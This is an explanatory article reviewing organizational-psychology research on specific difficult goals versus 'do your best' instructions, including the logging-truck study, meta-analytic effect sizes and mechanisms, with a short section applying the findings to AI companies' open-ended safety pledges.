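# Specific targets versus "do your best" goals, and what the research predicts for AI safety pledges without targets

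## What is a "do your best" goal, and what has it been compared with?

A "do your best" goal is an instruction to try hard without a stated level to reach, so each person decides what counts as enough. A supervisor who hands a typist a stack of letters and says "do your best" has set one. A supervisor who asks for forty letters by five o'clock, in an office where most typists finish thirty, has set a specific difficult goal, which is a stated level of performance, usually with a time limit, that only a minority would reach without extra effort. Since the 1960s, organizational psychologists have compared the two in laboratories and workplaces, and people with specific difficult goals have usually performed better.

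### Terms

Locke, Shaw and colleagues (1980), in *Goal Setting and Task Performance*, define a goal as what a person is trying to accomplish. Quotas, deadlines and budgets are similar concepts. By this definition a goal exists in a person's mind, so an employee who quietly rejects an assigned goal is working toward something else, and the assigned goal then has little effect on what the employee does. Some experimenters therefore ask participants what level they are actually aiming for. Mento, Cartledge and Locke (1980) did this in two experiments on a test of perceptual speed, and participants' answers predicted performance better than any other measure of motivation they took.

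Goal specificity is how exactly a goal states what a person has to reach. "Sell more insurance" is low in specificity and "sell twenty policies in March" is high. Goal difficulty is how high the stated level is relative to what people usually achieve. The two can vary separately: "sell one policy in March" is just as specific as "sell twenty" but far easier. Researchers often express difficulty as the chance of success. In a jigsaw-puzzle experiment that Locke and colleagues review, Frost and Mahoney set goals that people had a 50%, 13.5% or 2.6% chance of reaching, and found no difference in performance. The reviewers attribute this to the goals running only from medium to very hard, with no easy goal for comparison. That is plausible, though they offered the explanation after seeing the result.

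Goal difficulty is also separate from task difficulty. The task is the work itself, and the goal is how well or how fast a person has to do it. Writing a physics book is a harder task than writing a thank-you note, whatever the deadlines. A person can usually meet a hard goal on a simple task by working harder, but a hard task may require knowledge they can't gain in time, however hard they work.

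Nearly all the goals in the early experiments were performance goals, which set a score or result to reach, such as a number of units or a profit level. A learning goal sets a number of methods or strategies to discover. For a chess player, winning three games this month is a performance goal, and finding four new ways to open a game is a learning goal. On complex work that people do not yet know how to do, the choice between the two can affect the outcome.

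### Where the research came from

Mento, Steel and Karren (1987), in *A Meta-Analytic Study of the Effects of Goal Setting on Task Performance*, trace goal-setting research to two sources, one industrial and one academic. In industry, Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management" in the early twentieth century, wanted managers to give each worker a specific assignment every day. Many firms later adopted "management by objectives", in which managers and staff agree on targets and review them. The academic work began with psychologists at Würzburg in Germany who studied intention around 1900.

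In 1935, the British psychologist C. A. Mace told one group to do their best on a task and gave another group a specific goal. Locke (2013), in *The Case for Inductive Theory Building*, recalls that the group with specific goals did better according to Mace's graph, but that Mace apparently ran no statistical tests to check whether the difference could be due to chance. Locke learned of the study as a graduate student at Cornell, from a 1954 textbook by two of his teachers, Thomas Ryan and Patricia Smith.

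Ryan and Smith were writing against behaviorism, which then dominated American laboratories. It explained behavior through outside stimuli and their consequences and left out conscious thought. According to Latham's *The Emergence of Theory* (2007), Ryan and Smith thought it useless and even misleading to translate a worker's goals into stimuli and responses. They held that effort depends on things such as how attractive the goal is, how directly the work seems to lead to it, and whether the person expects to be able to do the work. Ryan went on to argue that the most immediate cause of most of what people do is their intention to do it, and that research on motivation should start with intentions and work backward to more distant causes such as needs or upbringing.

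Locke took up that program in his doctoral dissertation. He repeated Mace's comparison with statistical tests and again found that specific, challenging goals led to better performance than "do your best". He also found that performance rose roughly in a straight line as goals got harder, up to the limits of people's ability and commitment. This second result contradicted the psychologist John Atkinson's theory that motivation is highest when the chance of success is about even. Locke preferred the word "goal" to Ryan's "intention" because people at work already talked about goals.

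Locke's 1968 paper, *Toward a Theory of Task Motivation and Incentives*, set out two propositions that later researchers tested repeatedly. The first is that hard goals, if people accept them, lead to higher performance than easy goals. The second is that specific hard goals lead to higher performance than general goals, "do your best" instructions or no goal. Locke also argued that money, time limits and information about results affect performance only through the goals and intentions that people form in response. The two propositions do not depend on this much bolder claim.

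Many commentators doubted that laboratory results would hold in real workplaces. Gary Latham had meanwhile found the benefits of goal setting independently, in field research, and he and Locke became long-term collaborators. They published their full theory in a 1990 book, after twenty-five years and some 400 studies by themselves and others. Locke says they had no theory in advance and built one by trying to fit together every existing study, including those that found no effect. He defends this approach, but conditions added to explain past failures will fit those failures almost automatically, so only later studies can test the conditions properly.

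### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence comes from variations on one design. A researcher chooses a task whose output can be counted or scored, such as adding numbers, sorting cards, listing ideas or typing. The researcher often runs a short practice round to measure each participant's ability, then sets the goals. Seitchik and Harkins (2014) stress that goals in this research are specific numeric levels that the experimenter sets before the work begins and urges participants to reach, not general orientations such as being cooperative.

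Next comes random assignment. Suppose the task is to solve addition problems for thirty minutes. Chance decides who goes into which group:

- The first group has a specific difficult goal, say 65 problems, a number that about one person in ten reached in a trial run.
- The second group has a specific easy goal, say 25 problems.
- The third group hears "do your best".

Everyone gets the same problems and the same half hour, and the researcher compares the groups' average number of correct answers. Because people were assigned to groups at random, the groups should differ in arithmetic skill and energy only by chance, so a large gap in output can be attributed to the instruction. Studies that only ask employees how hard their goals are and then look up their results can't rule out that abler employees chose or were given harder goals.

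Small details of the procedure can distort the comparison. In a few experiments, people with the easy goal were told to stop working once they reached it, so they could hardly exceed it. This made the hard goal look more effective than it was, and Mento and colleagues therefore left three such publications out of their calculations.

Some researchers told the comparison group to do its best, and others gave it no goal. Locke and colleagues treated the two as equivalent, reasoning that most people without a goal were probably trying to do their best anyway. That is a reasonable guess about volunteers in a laboratory with an experimenter watching. But we can't tell much from the pooled results about whether telling people to do their best works better than giving them no goal.

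A larger complication is that some studies changed two features of the goal at once. Mento and colleagues sorted the literature into 70 studies that compared hard goals with easy ones and 49 that compared specific hard goals with general goals, "do your best" or no goal. They labeled the second comparison "goal specificity/difficulty" because the two qualities changed together. In the addition example, the first group's goal is both more exact and higher than the third's, so either feature could explain why the first group did better. To isolate specificity, a researcher would have to find out what level people privately aim for when they hear "do your best", then give another group exactly that level as a stated number. Few of the early experiments attempted this.

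Most of the experiments show that goals that are both specific and difficult beat vague ones, so the familiar summary that specific goals beat vague ones leaves out difficulty. The evidence that hard goals outperform easy ones is a reason to expect little from an exact target that everyone would reach anyway.

### How to read the results

Studies of typists count letters and studies of students count sums, so researchers need a common unit to compare them. The usual one is the effect size *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups:

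*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far individuals typically fall from their group's average. Suppose the do-your-best group solves 50 problems on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the group with the specific, difficult goal solves 55 with the same spread. Then *d* = (55 − 50) / 10 = 0.5. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the average person in the specific-goal group outscores about 69% of the do-your-best group. If one picks a person at random from each group, the one with the specific goal does better about 64% of the time, so a *d* of 0.5 is a clear advantage for the group but a weak guide to any individual.

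Effect size also differs from percentage gain. The better group in the example solved 10% more problems. If individual scores had varied half as much, with a standard deviation of 5, the same gain would have given a *d* of 1.0. A modest improvement in output can therefore produce a large effect size on a task where people's scores are similar.

In a meta-analysis, researchers combine the effect sizes of many studies into one average, usually giving larger studies more weight. Earlier reviewers had mostly counted how many studies came out for and against a claim, which treats a tiny gain and a huge one alike. Mento and colleagues also corrected their figures for measurement error, because noise in the scores makes *d* too small. They put the average reliability of performance ratings at 0.80 and of objective measures at 0.92, where 1 is perfect. The standard correction divides *d* by the square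 root of the reliability, so a raw 0.50 becomes about 0.56 for ratings and 0.52 for objective measures. Two meta-analyses of the same studies can differ by this much because only one applies the correction.

They also checked whether the studies agreed with one another. Results from small experiments vary by chance. Under the rule they adopted, chance had to account for more than 75% of the variation between studies before they would treat the studies as measuring a single effect. Neither of their two comparisons met that threshold, which suggested that the size of the effect depends on circumstances that a single average can hide. The average could also be too high if researchers publish their successes more readily than their failures, because the analysis drew mainly on published work.

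### Why the comparison bears on AI developers

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence make many public promises about safety. Many of these are open-ended pledges, which promise effort but state no level, deadline or test of success. A company that promises to take safety seriously, or to invest heavily in it, decides for itself what counts as enough, as does the typist who is told "do your best". If the findings carry over, such a company should do less for safety than it would under a demanding and exact commitment. That is a large extrapolation, though, because the experiments mostly concern individuals who receive a goal from someone else and work on a task with a countable output, while a company writes its own pledge and safety has no agreed unit of output.

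## How much better do people do with a specific, difficult target?

On average, people given a specific, difficult goal outperform those told to do their best or given no goal by roughly a third to a half of a standard deviation. That puts the average person with a target ahead of about two-thirds of the people without one. Results vary widely between studies, and the most famous study, on logging trucks, found a far larger gain.

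### Logging trucks

In the 1970s Gary Latham was the staff psychologist at Weyerhaeuser, an American forest-products company. Loggers there were told to do their best when they loaded timber onto trucks, which they then drove to a mill, where each truck was weighed on arrival. Overloading was illegal and crews had to judge the weight by eye, so they had a reason to stop early, and the trucks usually traveled far below the legal limit.

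In *The "practical significance" of Locke's theory of goal setting*, Latham and Baldes (1975) tracked the net weight of 36 trucks at six logging operations for twelve consecutive months. According to a student's summary of the paper (Borst, 2021), the crews in Oklahoma worked for three months under the old "do your best" instruction. They then received a target of 94% of the legal net weight, with no extra pay for reaching it, and the researchers recorded weights for another nine months. Average loads rose from the low 60s to over 80% of the legal weight in the first month, then to over 90% within the next few months, and stayed there until the end of the study.

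A truck that is 90% full carries 50% more than one that is 60% full, so a company needs a third fewer trips to move the same amount of timber. In a reprint of the report, Latham and Baldes (1981) write that the company's accountants estimated that moving the same additional timber without the target would have required a quarter of a million dollars for extra trucks alone.

The study had no control group that continued under "do your best" while other crews had the target. Latham and Baldes instead compared the crews with their own earlier results, in what is called a time-series design. Other changes at about the same time could therefore have contributed, such as the season, the type of timber or how much attention managers paid to the crews. Rivalry between drivers aiming at the same figure could also have helped. But a slow drift in conditions would not explain a jump of some twenty percentage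 points within a month, and a burst of enthusiasm would probably have faded within nine months. The drivers also behaved as if they were working toward that particular number. According to Locke and colleagues, some of them suggested small modifications to the trucks so that they could judge the weight more accurately.

The target very probably caused much of the gain, but the size of the gain is a poor guide to what targets do elsewhere. The crews started with loads at only 60% of the limit, so they could improve a great deal with little more than care. Few workplaces have that much room for easy improvement.

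A smaller study of loggers had a stronger design. Latham (2001), in *The Reciprocal Transfer of Learning from Journals to Practice*, recalls that he and a colleague randomly assigned crews either a specific high goal for cutting trees or the instruction to "do your best". Within the first week, the crews with the specific goal had higher productivity and better attendance. Mento and colleagues calculated an effect size of 0.59 for this experiment, with a sample of 40. That is a clear advantage, but far less dramatic than the truck result.

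### Engineers and scientists

Weyerhaeuser's senior managers then asked Latham how to motivate the company's engineers and scientists. The four directors of research and development disagreed. One favored praise, another public recognition and a third money. The director who favored money also thought it would be insulting to ask scientists, most of whom had graduate degrees, to set goals, so Latham wrote "do your best" on the flip chart. Another director wanted employees to help set their goals, and yet another wanted to assign goals, since the directors had assigned goals themselves. They could not settle the argument, so they bet on the result and decided to test all of the options.

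Latham, Terence Mitchell and Dennis Dossett published the experiment in 1978. It crossed three kinds of goal with three kinds of reward, which made nine conditions:

- The goal was either assigned by a supervisor, set jointly by the supervisor and the employee, or "do your best".
- The reward was praise, public recognition or money.

Mitchell worried that people in different conditions would talk to each other about the study, so the researchers added a tenth group in Oklahoma, a comparison group with no goals or rewards. They judged performance against a list of specific things that excellent engineers and scientists do, based on their analysis of the job. Mento and colleagues give a sample of 132 for the study. If that number covers all ten conditions, each had only about thirteen people.

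Engineers told to do their best received feedback and either praise, recognition or money, but still did no better than the comparison group. This is one of the few direct tests of whether a do-your-best goal is any better than no goal. The groups were so small, though, that the researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit. The comparison group also worked in another state, so it may have differed from the others in more than its goals.

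Two accounts of a study of engineers disagree about whether assigned goals improved performance. Locke and colleagues, including Latham, wrote in a 1980 review that engineers who set or were assigned specific, hard goals performed significantly better than the do-your-best and comparison groups. Eight months later, Latham, Steele and Saari (1981) wrote in *The Effects of Participation and Goal Difficulty on Performance* that only the engineers who took part in setting their goals had outperformed those two groups. The 1981 account is more detailed and is probably the better guide. If it is right, the specific, assigned goals brought no reliable improvement over "do your best".

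Latham and colleagues attribute the difference to how high the goals were. Engineers who helped set their goals chose significantly higher ones than supervisors assigned to other engineers, although both groups accepted their goals equally well. In 1981 the researchers tested this explanation on 86 students, who had twenty minutes to calculate average ratings and convert them into grades. Some students agreed on a goal with the experimenter, others received goals of the same height, and a final group received goals from the top quarter of the range. The final group's goals averaged about 55 grades, and the others averaged 43. After adjustment for ability, the students with the highest goals completed about 53 grades, and the other groups completed between 46 and 48.

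This fits the idea that the level of the goal matters more than who sets it, but the evidence is thin. The overall test for differences between the groups was not statistically significant, and the researchers relied on a preplanned comparison of two groups. They also excluded fourteen students who had not accepted their goals, which may have made hard goals look more effective than they were if the students who rejected them would have done badly.

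### What happens when researchers pool the studies

In their 1980 review, Locke and colleagues counted 51 studies that wholly or partly supported the claim that people do better with specific, hard goals than with "do your best" goals or no goal, and two that did not. The count is generous because it includes studies in which only some participants showed the effect, or in which a group only improved on its own earlier results, as the truck crews did.

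In the best-known estimate of the effect, Mento and colleagues combined 49 studies, with 5,844 participants, that compared specific, difficult goals with "do your best" goals. The average advantage for specific, difficult goals was *d* = 0.44 after correction for measurement error. The truck study, the best-known demonstration of goal setting, was not among the 49. Hard goals had a larger average advantage over easy ones, 0.58 across 70 studies. The two sets of studies differ in other ways, but it would make sense for "do your best" to be harder to beat than an easy goal. People told to do their best may work fairly hard, while people with an easy goal can stop once they reach it.

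Mento and colleagues converted *d* into output using a method from the psychologists John Hunter and Frank Schmidt. All the conversions they published come out at *d* times 20%, which amounts to assuming that the standard deviation of workers' output is a fifth of the average. A *d* of 0.44 then becomes a gain of 8.9%. This result depends on the assumption, since the same *d* means a larger gain in jobs where workers' output varies more.

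The average also combines laboratory and field results, which differ. The table separates them by type of study. The row for field experiments alone is calculated from the other figures, and the last column applies the 20% conversion to each row.

| Studies | Number | People | Corrected *d* | Implied gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49 | 5,844 | 0.44 | 8.9% |
| Laboratory | 26 | 2,512 | 0.57 | 11.4% |
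| Field | 23 | 3,332 | 0.35 | 7.0% |
| Field, experiments only | 15 | 1,551 | 0.37 | 7.5% |
| Field, correlational only | 8 | 1,781 | 0.33 | 6.6% |

In a 2002 summary of their theory, Locke and Latham cite a range of 0.42 to 0.80 for the advantage of specific difficult goals over "do your best". The low end matches the estimate from Mento and colleagues. The high end seems to come from Hunter and Schmidt, who used a separate review of field experiments in which goal setting raised output by a median of 16% over untreated groups. They converted that 16% into a *d* of 0.80, which again assumes that the standard deviation of output is 20% of the average. If it were 40% in those jobs, the same gain would give a *d* of 0.40. The 0.80 figure therefore deserves much less weight than estimates calculated from the actual spread of scores.

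### Why the effect is smaller in the field

Study design explains very little of the gap between laboratory and field studies. Eight of the field studies were correlational, meaning that researchers measured employees' existing goals and performance without assigning anything, but removing them only raises the field average from 0.35 to 0.37. Mento and colleagues tested five features that might explain differences between studies, including feedback, incentives and participants' education. In a regression on the 35 studies with complete information, the setting was the only feature that made a statistically significant difference.

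Part of the gap may come from how researchers calculate *d*. A student adding numbers for half an hour controls nearly everything that affects the score, but a logging crew's timber per hour also depends on equipment, terrain and weather. Latham recalls that executives at the American Pulpwood Association, where he worked before Weyerhaeuser, knew this. Such outside influences spread the scores more widely, which lowers *d* for the same improvement in effort.

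The rest of the gap probably reflects a real difference in how much a target can do in each setting. Laboratory participants have a single task, a short time limit, an experimenter watching and few reasons to reject the goal. Employees have several duties, and they usually have some idea of what their boss expects even without a stated figure, so a new target adds less to what they already know.

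The field figure is the better starting point for predicting what happens in an organization, and it is also more consistent across studies. Chance accounts for about 89% of the variation among the field results, above the 75% threshold that Mento and colleagues applied, but for only 57% of the variation among the laboratory results. The field studies largely agree on a modest effect of about 0.35, while the size of the laboratory effect depends heavily on the task or procedure.

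### Newer syntheses

By the 2010s, several research teams had pooled the results of these studies. In *Unique Effects of Setting Goals on Behavior Change*, Epton, Currie and Armitage (2017) reported that earlier average effect sizes for specific goals, compared with "do your best" or no goal, ranged from 0.42 to 0.56. These estimates are not fully independent, because the teams used many of the same experiments. They also differ in quality. Mento and colleagues rejected a 1984 meta-analysis by Thomas Chidester and Charles Grigsby as seriously flawed, partly because it gave inaccurate sample sizes.

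Epton and her colleagues also criticized the earlier meta-analyses because most included correlational studies and relied on published work. For their own review, they included only randomized trials and searched for unpublished ones, including dissertations. The review covered every kind of behavior, from arithmetic and energy saving to diet and exercise. Each trial had to compare two conditions that were identical except for the goal. This rule kept the estimate free of the effects of counseling, reminders and payments, which many programs combine with goals.

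The search found 141 papers with 384 separate results from 16,523 people. The average *d* was 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.41), which Epton and colleagues describe as a small positive effect. This average is close to the field estimate from thirty years earlier, even though the two reviews cover mostly different studies and behaviors.

The two numbers measure slightly different things. Epton and colleagues measured the effect of adding any goal, including an easy one. They found that goals worked better when they were difficult, set publicly or shared by a group, so their average probably understates the effect of a goal that is both specific and difficult. However, each paper contributed nearly three results on average, and results from the same participants are usually similar, so the 384 results provide less evidence than the same number of independent results would.

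In sport, Williamson and colleagues found that goals had an average effect of 0.47 on performance, with large differences between types of goal. Athletes and coaches usually distinguish goals about winning, goals about a personal standard, such as a time or a distance, and process goals, which concern technique, such as keeping the elbow high in each stroke. *Mapping 50 Years of Sport Psychology–Performance Meta-Analyses* (Lochbaum and Lane, 2025) reviewed 73 meta-analyses of athletes. It lists process goals among the interventions that often have medium-to-large effects, but reports negligible or inconsistent effects for ego-oriented goals, which are about outdoing other people. The review mapped the research without judging the quality of each estimate, so this ranking is rough. It suggests that an average across all types of goal can mislead a coach, since what the goal is about may matter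 as much as having one.

### Large experiments with students

Some of the largest recent field experiments took place in universities, and their results are much less encouraging. Rezaei, Sonnabend and Westbrock (2025), in *Overconfidence and Goal-Setting*, list several in which goal setting produced "underwhelming results". They report that earlier interventions in education either had no effect on exam scores or raised them by less than 1.8 points out of 100.

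Their own experiment had 2,729 first-year students at two European universities. They preregistered it, publishing their hypotheses and methods before seeing the results, so they could not choose whichever analysis looked best afterward. They randomly assigned the students to three equal groups. One group set a personal goal for an upcoming exam. Another did the same and received a small payment for reaching it, about two euros per student on average. The control group set no goals.

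Students with a rewarded goal scored 1.8 points higher than the control group and 1.2 points higher than students with an unrewarded goal. The unrewarded goal, which is closest to ordinary goal setting, therefore raised scores by about 0.6 points. If exam scores had a standard deviation of 15 to 20 points, which would not be unusual, the largest effect in this experiment would be a *d* of about 0.1, less than a third of the average that Epton and colleagues found.

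Rezaei and colleagues think that many students set their goals too high because ambitious goals make them feel good about themselves. The payment gave students a reason to be realistic, and they lowered their goals by about 8%. The most confident students did worse with an unrewarded goal than similar students in the control group, and this accounts for the whole difference between rewarded and unrewarded goals. The researchers suggest that these students either choked under pressure or gave up to protect their self-image.

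These experiments differ from the earlier research in ways that make them a poor refutation of it. The students chose their own goals, whereas in the standard experiment a researcher assigns a goal that is difficult for most people but achievable. Students in the control group also had a grade to work for, and many presumably had a target in mind already. Asking someone to write down a goal for an exam is a weaker intervention than giving a specific target to someone who had none.

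But the weaker intervention is also more realistic. Outside the laboratory, people and organizations often choose their own goals and face pressures unrelated to those goals. The exam also came weeks after the students set their goals, so the goals had plenty of time to lose their effect. A researcher who wanted to know whether goal setting would improve university grades would learn more from these experiments than from a twenty-minute arithmetic task.

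### How far to trust the evidence

The finding that specific, difficult goals usually help is about as well supported as any in the psychology of work. Researchers have found the effect among typists, loggers, telephone operators, schoolchildren and undergraduates. Locke and Latham's own involvement does not account for it. One or both of them worked on 15 of the 49 studies that Mento and colleagues pooled, but other researchers produced the remaining two-thirds or more. The size of the effect is much less certain.

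Many of the early samples were very small. Locke's first three experiments in the pooled set had 28, 36 and 41 participants and effect sizes of 1.05, 0.73 and 1.09. The four largest studies had between 378 and 864 participants and effect sizes between 0.14 and 0.37. The large studies also differ from the small ones in other ways, since two concern loggers and two concern high-school students learning from texts. Still, if journals had favored positive results, we would expect small studies to report larger effects.

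With 20 people in each group, an experiment's result is significant by the usual statistical standard only if the observed *d* is at least about 0.64. If the true effect is 0.35, most experiments of this size will miss that threshold, and the ones that reach it will be those in which chance exaggerated the effect. If researchers publish only the significant results, every published study will overstate the effect, and so will their average. Epton and colleagues reduced this problem by searching for unpublished trials, but they could not recover experiments that nobody wrote up.

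Confidence in the finding may also have discouraged people from checking it. In 1987, decades before preregistration became common in psychology, Mento and colleagues suggested that the relationship between goals and performance was a candidate for a scientific law, and concluded that there was little more to gain from replicating it. Most of the experiments behind the finding therefore come from a period when researchers could run several analyses and report the most favorable. The preregistered student experiment is a better test in this respect, and it found a much smaller effect, although it tested goals that students chose for themselves.

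Another weakness is that most laboratory tasks last less than an hour, too short for people to get bored with a goal, find ways around it or face a competing demand. In the truck study, the gains held for nine months after the crews received their target, but there was no control group. Few older studies combine random assignment, a large sample and a long period of work.

For simple work that people already know how to do, it is sensible to expect an effect of about 0.35 from replacing "do your best" with a difficult numerical target. For self-chosen goals on longer, more complicated work, such as studying for an exam, the effect may be closer to 0.1. Even the higher figure implies a gain in output of only about 7%, so the trucks' 50% improvement is not a sensible forecast.

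## Why do specific targets work, and what has to be in place first?

Specific, difficult targets work by changing what people do, since they add no skill, time or equipment. People with such a target concentrate on the work that counts toward it, try harder, keep going longer and look for better methods. They do this reliably only if they are committed to the target, can see their progress, have the means to reach it and have no conflicting goal.

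### What people do differently

Locke and Latham's theory has four mechanisms: direction of attention, effort, persistence and the search for strategies.

Goals direct people toward what they cover and away from the rest. In a 1969 experiment that Locke and colleagues describe, Locke and Bryan gave drivers feedback on five measures of their driving but assigned a goal for only one. The drivers improved significantly more on that measure than on the other four, which feedback alone can't explain because they received it on all five. Goals also do more than energize people. In a reaction-time experiment, participants sped up or slowed down according to their overall objective.

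Specific targets work partly because people spend less time on whatever the target leaves out. Rothkopf and Billington compared high-school students who had specific learning goals with students told to do their best. Those with specific goals spent at least as long on the relevant passages of a text and significantly less time on the others. This saves time, but it does harm if the other passages matter.

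The second mechanism is effort, which people adjust to what they think a goal requires. Sales (1970) gave students either a heavy or a light load of anagrams. Those with the heavier load said they were trying harder, had faster heart rates and produced more per unit of time, but they also made more errors. The heart rates are useful evidence because they don't depend on self-reports. But Sales varied the workload without assigning goals, so Locke and colleagues have to assume that the students set their own goals based on the workload.

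The claim that performance keeps rising with motivation contradicts the Yerkes–Dodson law, which says that people perform best when they are moderately motivated. Locke and colleagues accept that performance may fall when people become very anxious, especially on complex or poorly learned tasks, but they argue that great anxiety is a state of conflict and shouldn't count as high motivation. This distinction is partly a matter of definition, and it makes little difference to a manager whose target makes staff so anxious that they perform worse.

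Most laboratory experiments can't measure persistence, or effort extended over time, because everyone has to stop at the same moment. LaPorte and Nath (1976) let some participants read a passage for as long as they liked. Those asked to read well enough to answer 90% of twenty questions correctly spent more time reading than those asked to answer 25%. Mento and colleagues calculated an effect size of 0.65 for hard over easy goals in this study, which had 96 participants.

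The last mechanism, the search for strategies, depends more on thinking than on exertion. In Bandura and Simon (1977), dieters with a quota on mouthfuls began to eat more low-calorie foods that did not count toward it, and they saved up mouthfuls before going out to dinner. Similarly, the truck drivers suggested modifications to their vehicles. This mechanism is probably the most important one for complex work, since extra effort achieves little with the wrong method.

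Terborg (1976) tested whether goals work through such changes in behavior. He measured the share of time students spent looking at the text they were studying, and whether they used techniques such as writing notes in the margins. Students with specific goals did more of both. After he controlled for these two behaviors, goals had no remaining relationship with performance, as we would expect if goals improved learning only by changing how students studied. But the study had only 55 students. They also set their own goals, so the more diligent ones may have both chosen specific goals and studied better.

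### Why "do your best" falls short

People told to "do your best" may sincerely try, but they have no outside standard to compare their results with. A typist can feel she did her best whether she finishes thirty-one letters or thirty-eight, and she can decide what her best was after seeing the result. People therefore accept a wide range of results and tend to stop somewhere within it.

A higher goal raises the bottom of that range. Mento, Locke and Klein found in 1992 that people with higher goals expected less satisfaction from any given level of performance than people with lower goals. A student who wants an A is disappointed with a B that would delight a student hoping for a C, so the first student has a reason to keep studying when the second feels finished. The people who achieve the most are therefore not necessarily the most pleased with their results.

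Heath, Larrick and Wu proposed a more exact explanation in *Goals as Reference Points* (1999). They drew on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value outcomes. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point, which is often what they already have. Heath and colleagues argue that a goal can serve as the reference point instead. Two other properties of the theory then apply to goals:

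- Loss aversion: falling short by some amount feels worse than exceeding the goal by the same amount feels good.
- Diminishing sensitivity: each additional unit matters less the further a person is from the goal, in either direction.

A simple formula with invented numbers shows what this implies. Let *x* be a person's result minus the goal. Suppose that the value of a result is √*x* at or above the goal and −2√(−*x*) below it. If the goal is to solve 50 problems, one more problem is worth the following:

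| Problems solved | Change in value from one more problem |
|---|---|
| 40 → 41 | +0.32 |
| 49 → 50 | +2.00 |
| 50 → 51 | +1.00 |
| 60 → 61 | +0.15 |

A person who is one problem short of a goal gains about six times as much from solving the next problem as a person who is ten short. Once people pass the goal, the value of further work falls quickly. People with a "do your best" goal have no fixed point where the next problem becomes especially valuable, or have only a private one that is easy to move.

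The theory also predicts that people may put off work on a distant goal, because each early step brings little satisfaction. Nearer subgoals should help by keeping the person close to a reference point. Au and Feldman repeated the original study, *Goals as Reference Points*, in *Revisiting "Goals as Reference Points"* (2024). They report strong support for the prediction that people are more willing to exert effort when a goal is close than when it is far away. They also found that closer subgoals made reaching the overall goal more likely. A database of replication studies lists their replication as successful.

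These two results support diminishing sensitivity more directly than they support loss aversion, and psychologists disagree about how general loss aversion is. The explanation for goals does not depend on loss aversion, though. If people care most about differences close to a reference point, they will still work hardest just before they reach the goal. A bigger limitation is that the 1999 research relied heavily on hypothetical cases, which show how people expect to feel but may not show how long they would work.

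The theory also doesn't fit easily with the finding that performance keeps rising as goals get harder. If a very distant goal motivates people weakly, a very hard one should sometimes do worse than a moderate one. One possible explanation is that nobody stays far from the goal for long in a half-hour experiment, whereas a year-end target leaves people far from it for months.

### Precision and difficulty

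In 1989, Locke, Chah, Harrison and Lustgarten varied the specificity and the difficulty of goals separately, which most earlier experiments had not done. They found that difficulty determined the average level of performance, while specificity mainly reduced the differences between people's results. People interpret a vague goal in different ways, so their results vary more than they would with an exact goal. But an exact goal reduces this variation only to the extent that people control their own results. A salesperson whose customers are short of money may still miss an exact target by a long way.

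The invented numbers below show what this means for an office where five clerks process insurance claims.

| Instruction | Claims processed per day by each clerk (invented) | Average | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do your best" | 34, 42, 50, 58, 66 | 50 | 32 |
| "Process 45" (exact and easy) | 44, 45, 46, 47, 48 | 46 | 4 |
| "Process 65" (exact and difficult) | 52, 56, 60, 64, 68 | 60 | 16 |

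The easy target makes the office much more predictable. The slowest clerk improves from 34 claims to 44, but the fastest falls from 66 to 48, because 45 is now enough. The office processes fewer claims in total than it did with no target. The difficult target raises the average by ten claims, and the clerks' results still differ somewhat because they are not equally able.

Experiments also show that an exact number is not enough on its own. Organ (1977) gave people a proofreading goal equal to the median score of an earlier test group. Participants in every condition beat that number, even without the goal, and the goal brought no advantage. Locke, Mento and Katcher (1978) used a test of perceptual speed and found that people with a hard goal outperformed people told to do their best, but people with a moderate goal did not. The hard goal's advantage was 1.39 standard deviations, the largest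 among the 49 studies that Mento and colleagues pooled.

An exact, easy target still makes sense when the purpose is consistency. A bakery that sells 800-gram loaves gains nothing if some weigh a kilogram.

### Commitment

Goal commitment is how determined a person is to reach a goal and how unwilling they are to drop it. Without it, making a goal harder can make performance worse. Erez and Zidon (1984) gave technicians and engineers a series of increasingly difficult goals on a perceptual speed task. As the goals got harder, participants performed better as long as they accepted the goals and worse once they rejected them. Mento and colleagues left the study out of their calculations because each person worked at several levels of difficulty, which makes it hard to compute a comparable effect size. People may also have rejected goals because they realized they couldn't reach them, so it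 is difficult to separate a lack of commitment from a low expectation of success.

In a later meta-analysis of 83 samples, Klein, Wesson, Hollenbeck and Alge (1999) found that commitment was more strongly related to performance when goals were difficult. This makes sense, since people need little determination to reach an easy goal. People were more committed when they thought the goal was worth reaching and that they could reach it.

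Earlier researchers had struggled to find a link between commitment and performance. In 1980, Locke and colleagues reported that people's answers to direct questions about commitment had not predicted their performance. They suspected that the experiments were poorly designed or that people were bad at judging their own commitment. Another likely reason is that most volunteers in a short experiment accept whatever goal they are given, so their commitment varies too little to predict performance.

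Several methods can strengthen commitment, and the evidence for them varies.

**Making the goal public.** Hollenbeck, Williams and Klein (1989) found that, among 190 students with difficult academic goals, those whose goals were public were more committed to them than those whose goals were private. The review of randomized trials by Epton, Currie and Armitage likewise found that goals set publicly worked better. People probably find it more embarrassing to give up on a goal they have announced, but that depends on whether others can tell that they have given up. A student who has told her friends that she will average 90% can't easily claim success with 80%, but she could if she had only promised to work hard. The 1989 study did not test whether publicity also helps when the goal is vague.

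**Letting people help set the goal.** Mento and colleagues called the evidence inconclusive on whether people work harder for goals they helped to choose, though managers often assume they do. In six experiments with 267 participants, the assigned and jointly set goals were equally high. Jointly set goals had an average advantage of only 0.20, and assigned goals did better in two of the six. Four other studies that they could not include mostly found no difference. A supervisor's behavior may matter more. In a brainstorming experiment by Latham and Saari (1979), participants set higher goals when the experimenter was supportive.

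The review of field experiments that found a median gain of 16% from goal setting also found a median gain of 30% from individual pay incentives and 46% from the two together. The medians come from different sets of studies, so it may be a coincidence that the first two add up to the third. Locke and colleagues think that money makes people more committed to their goals. This fits several experiments in which money improved performance even among people whose goals were equally high, but questionnaires about commitment did not confirm it. The payment also has to be large enough. Pritchard and Curts (1973) found an effect when they offered three dollars for ten minutes of work, but none at fifty cents.

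### Feedback

Feedback shows people how far they are from the goal while they still have time to adjust. Locke and colleagues sorted the research by whether people had a specific, hard goal and whether they received feedback. The table shows the overall pattern.

| | Feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, hard goal | Performance improves | Little or no improvement |
| "Do your best" or no goal | Little or no improvement | Baseline |

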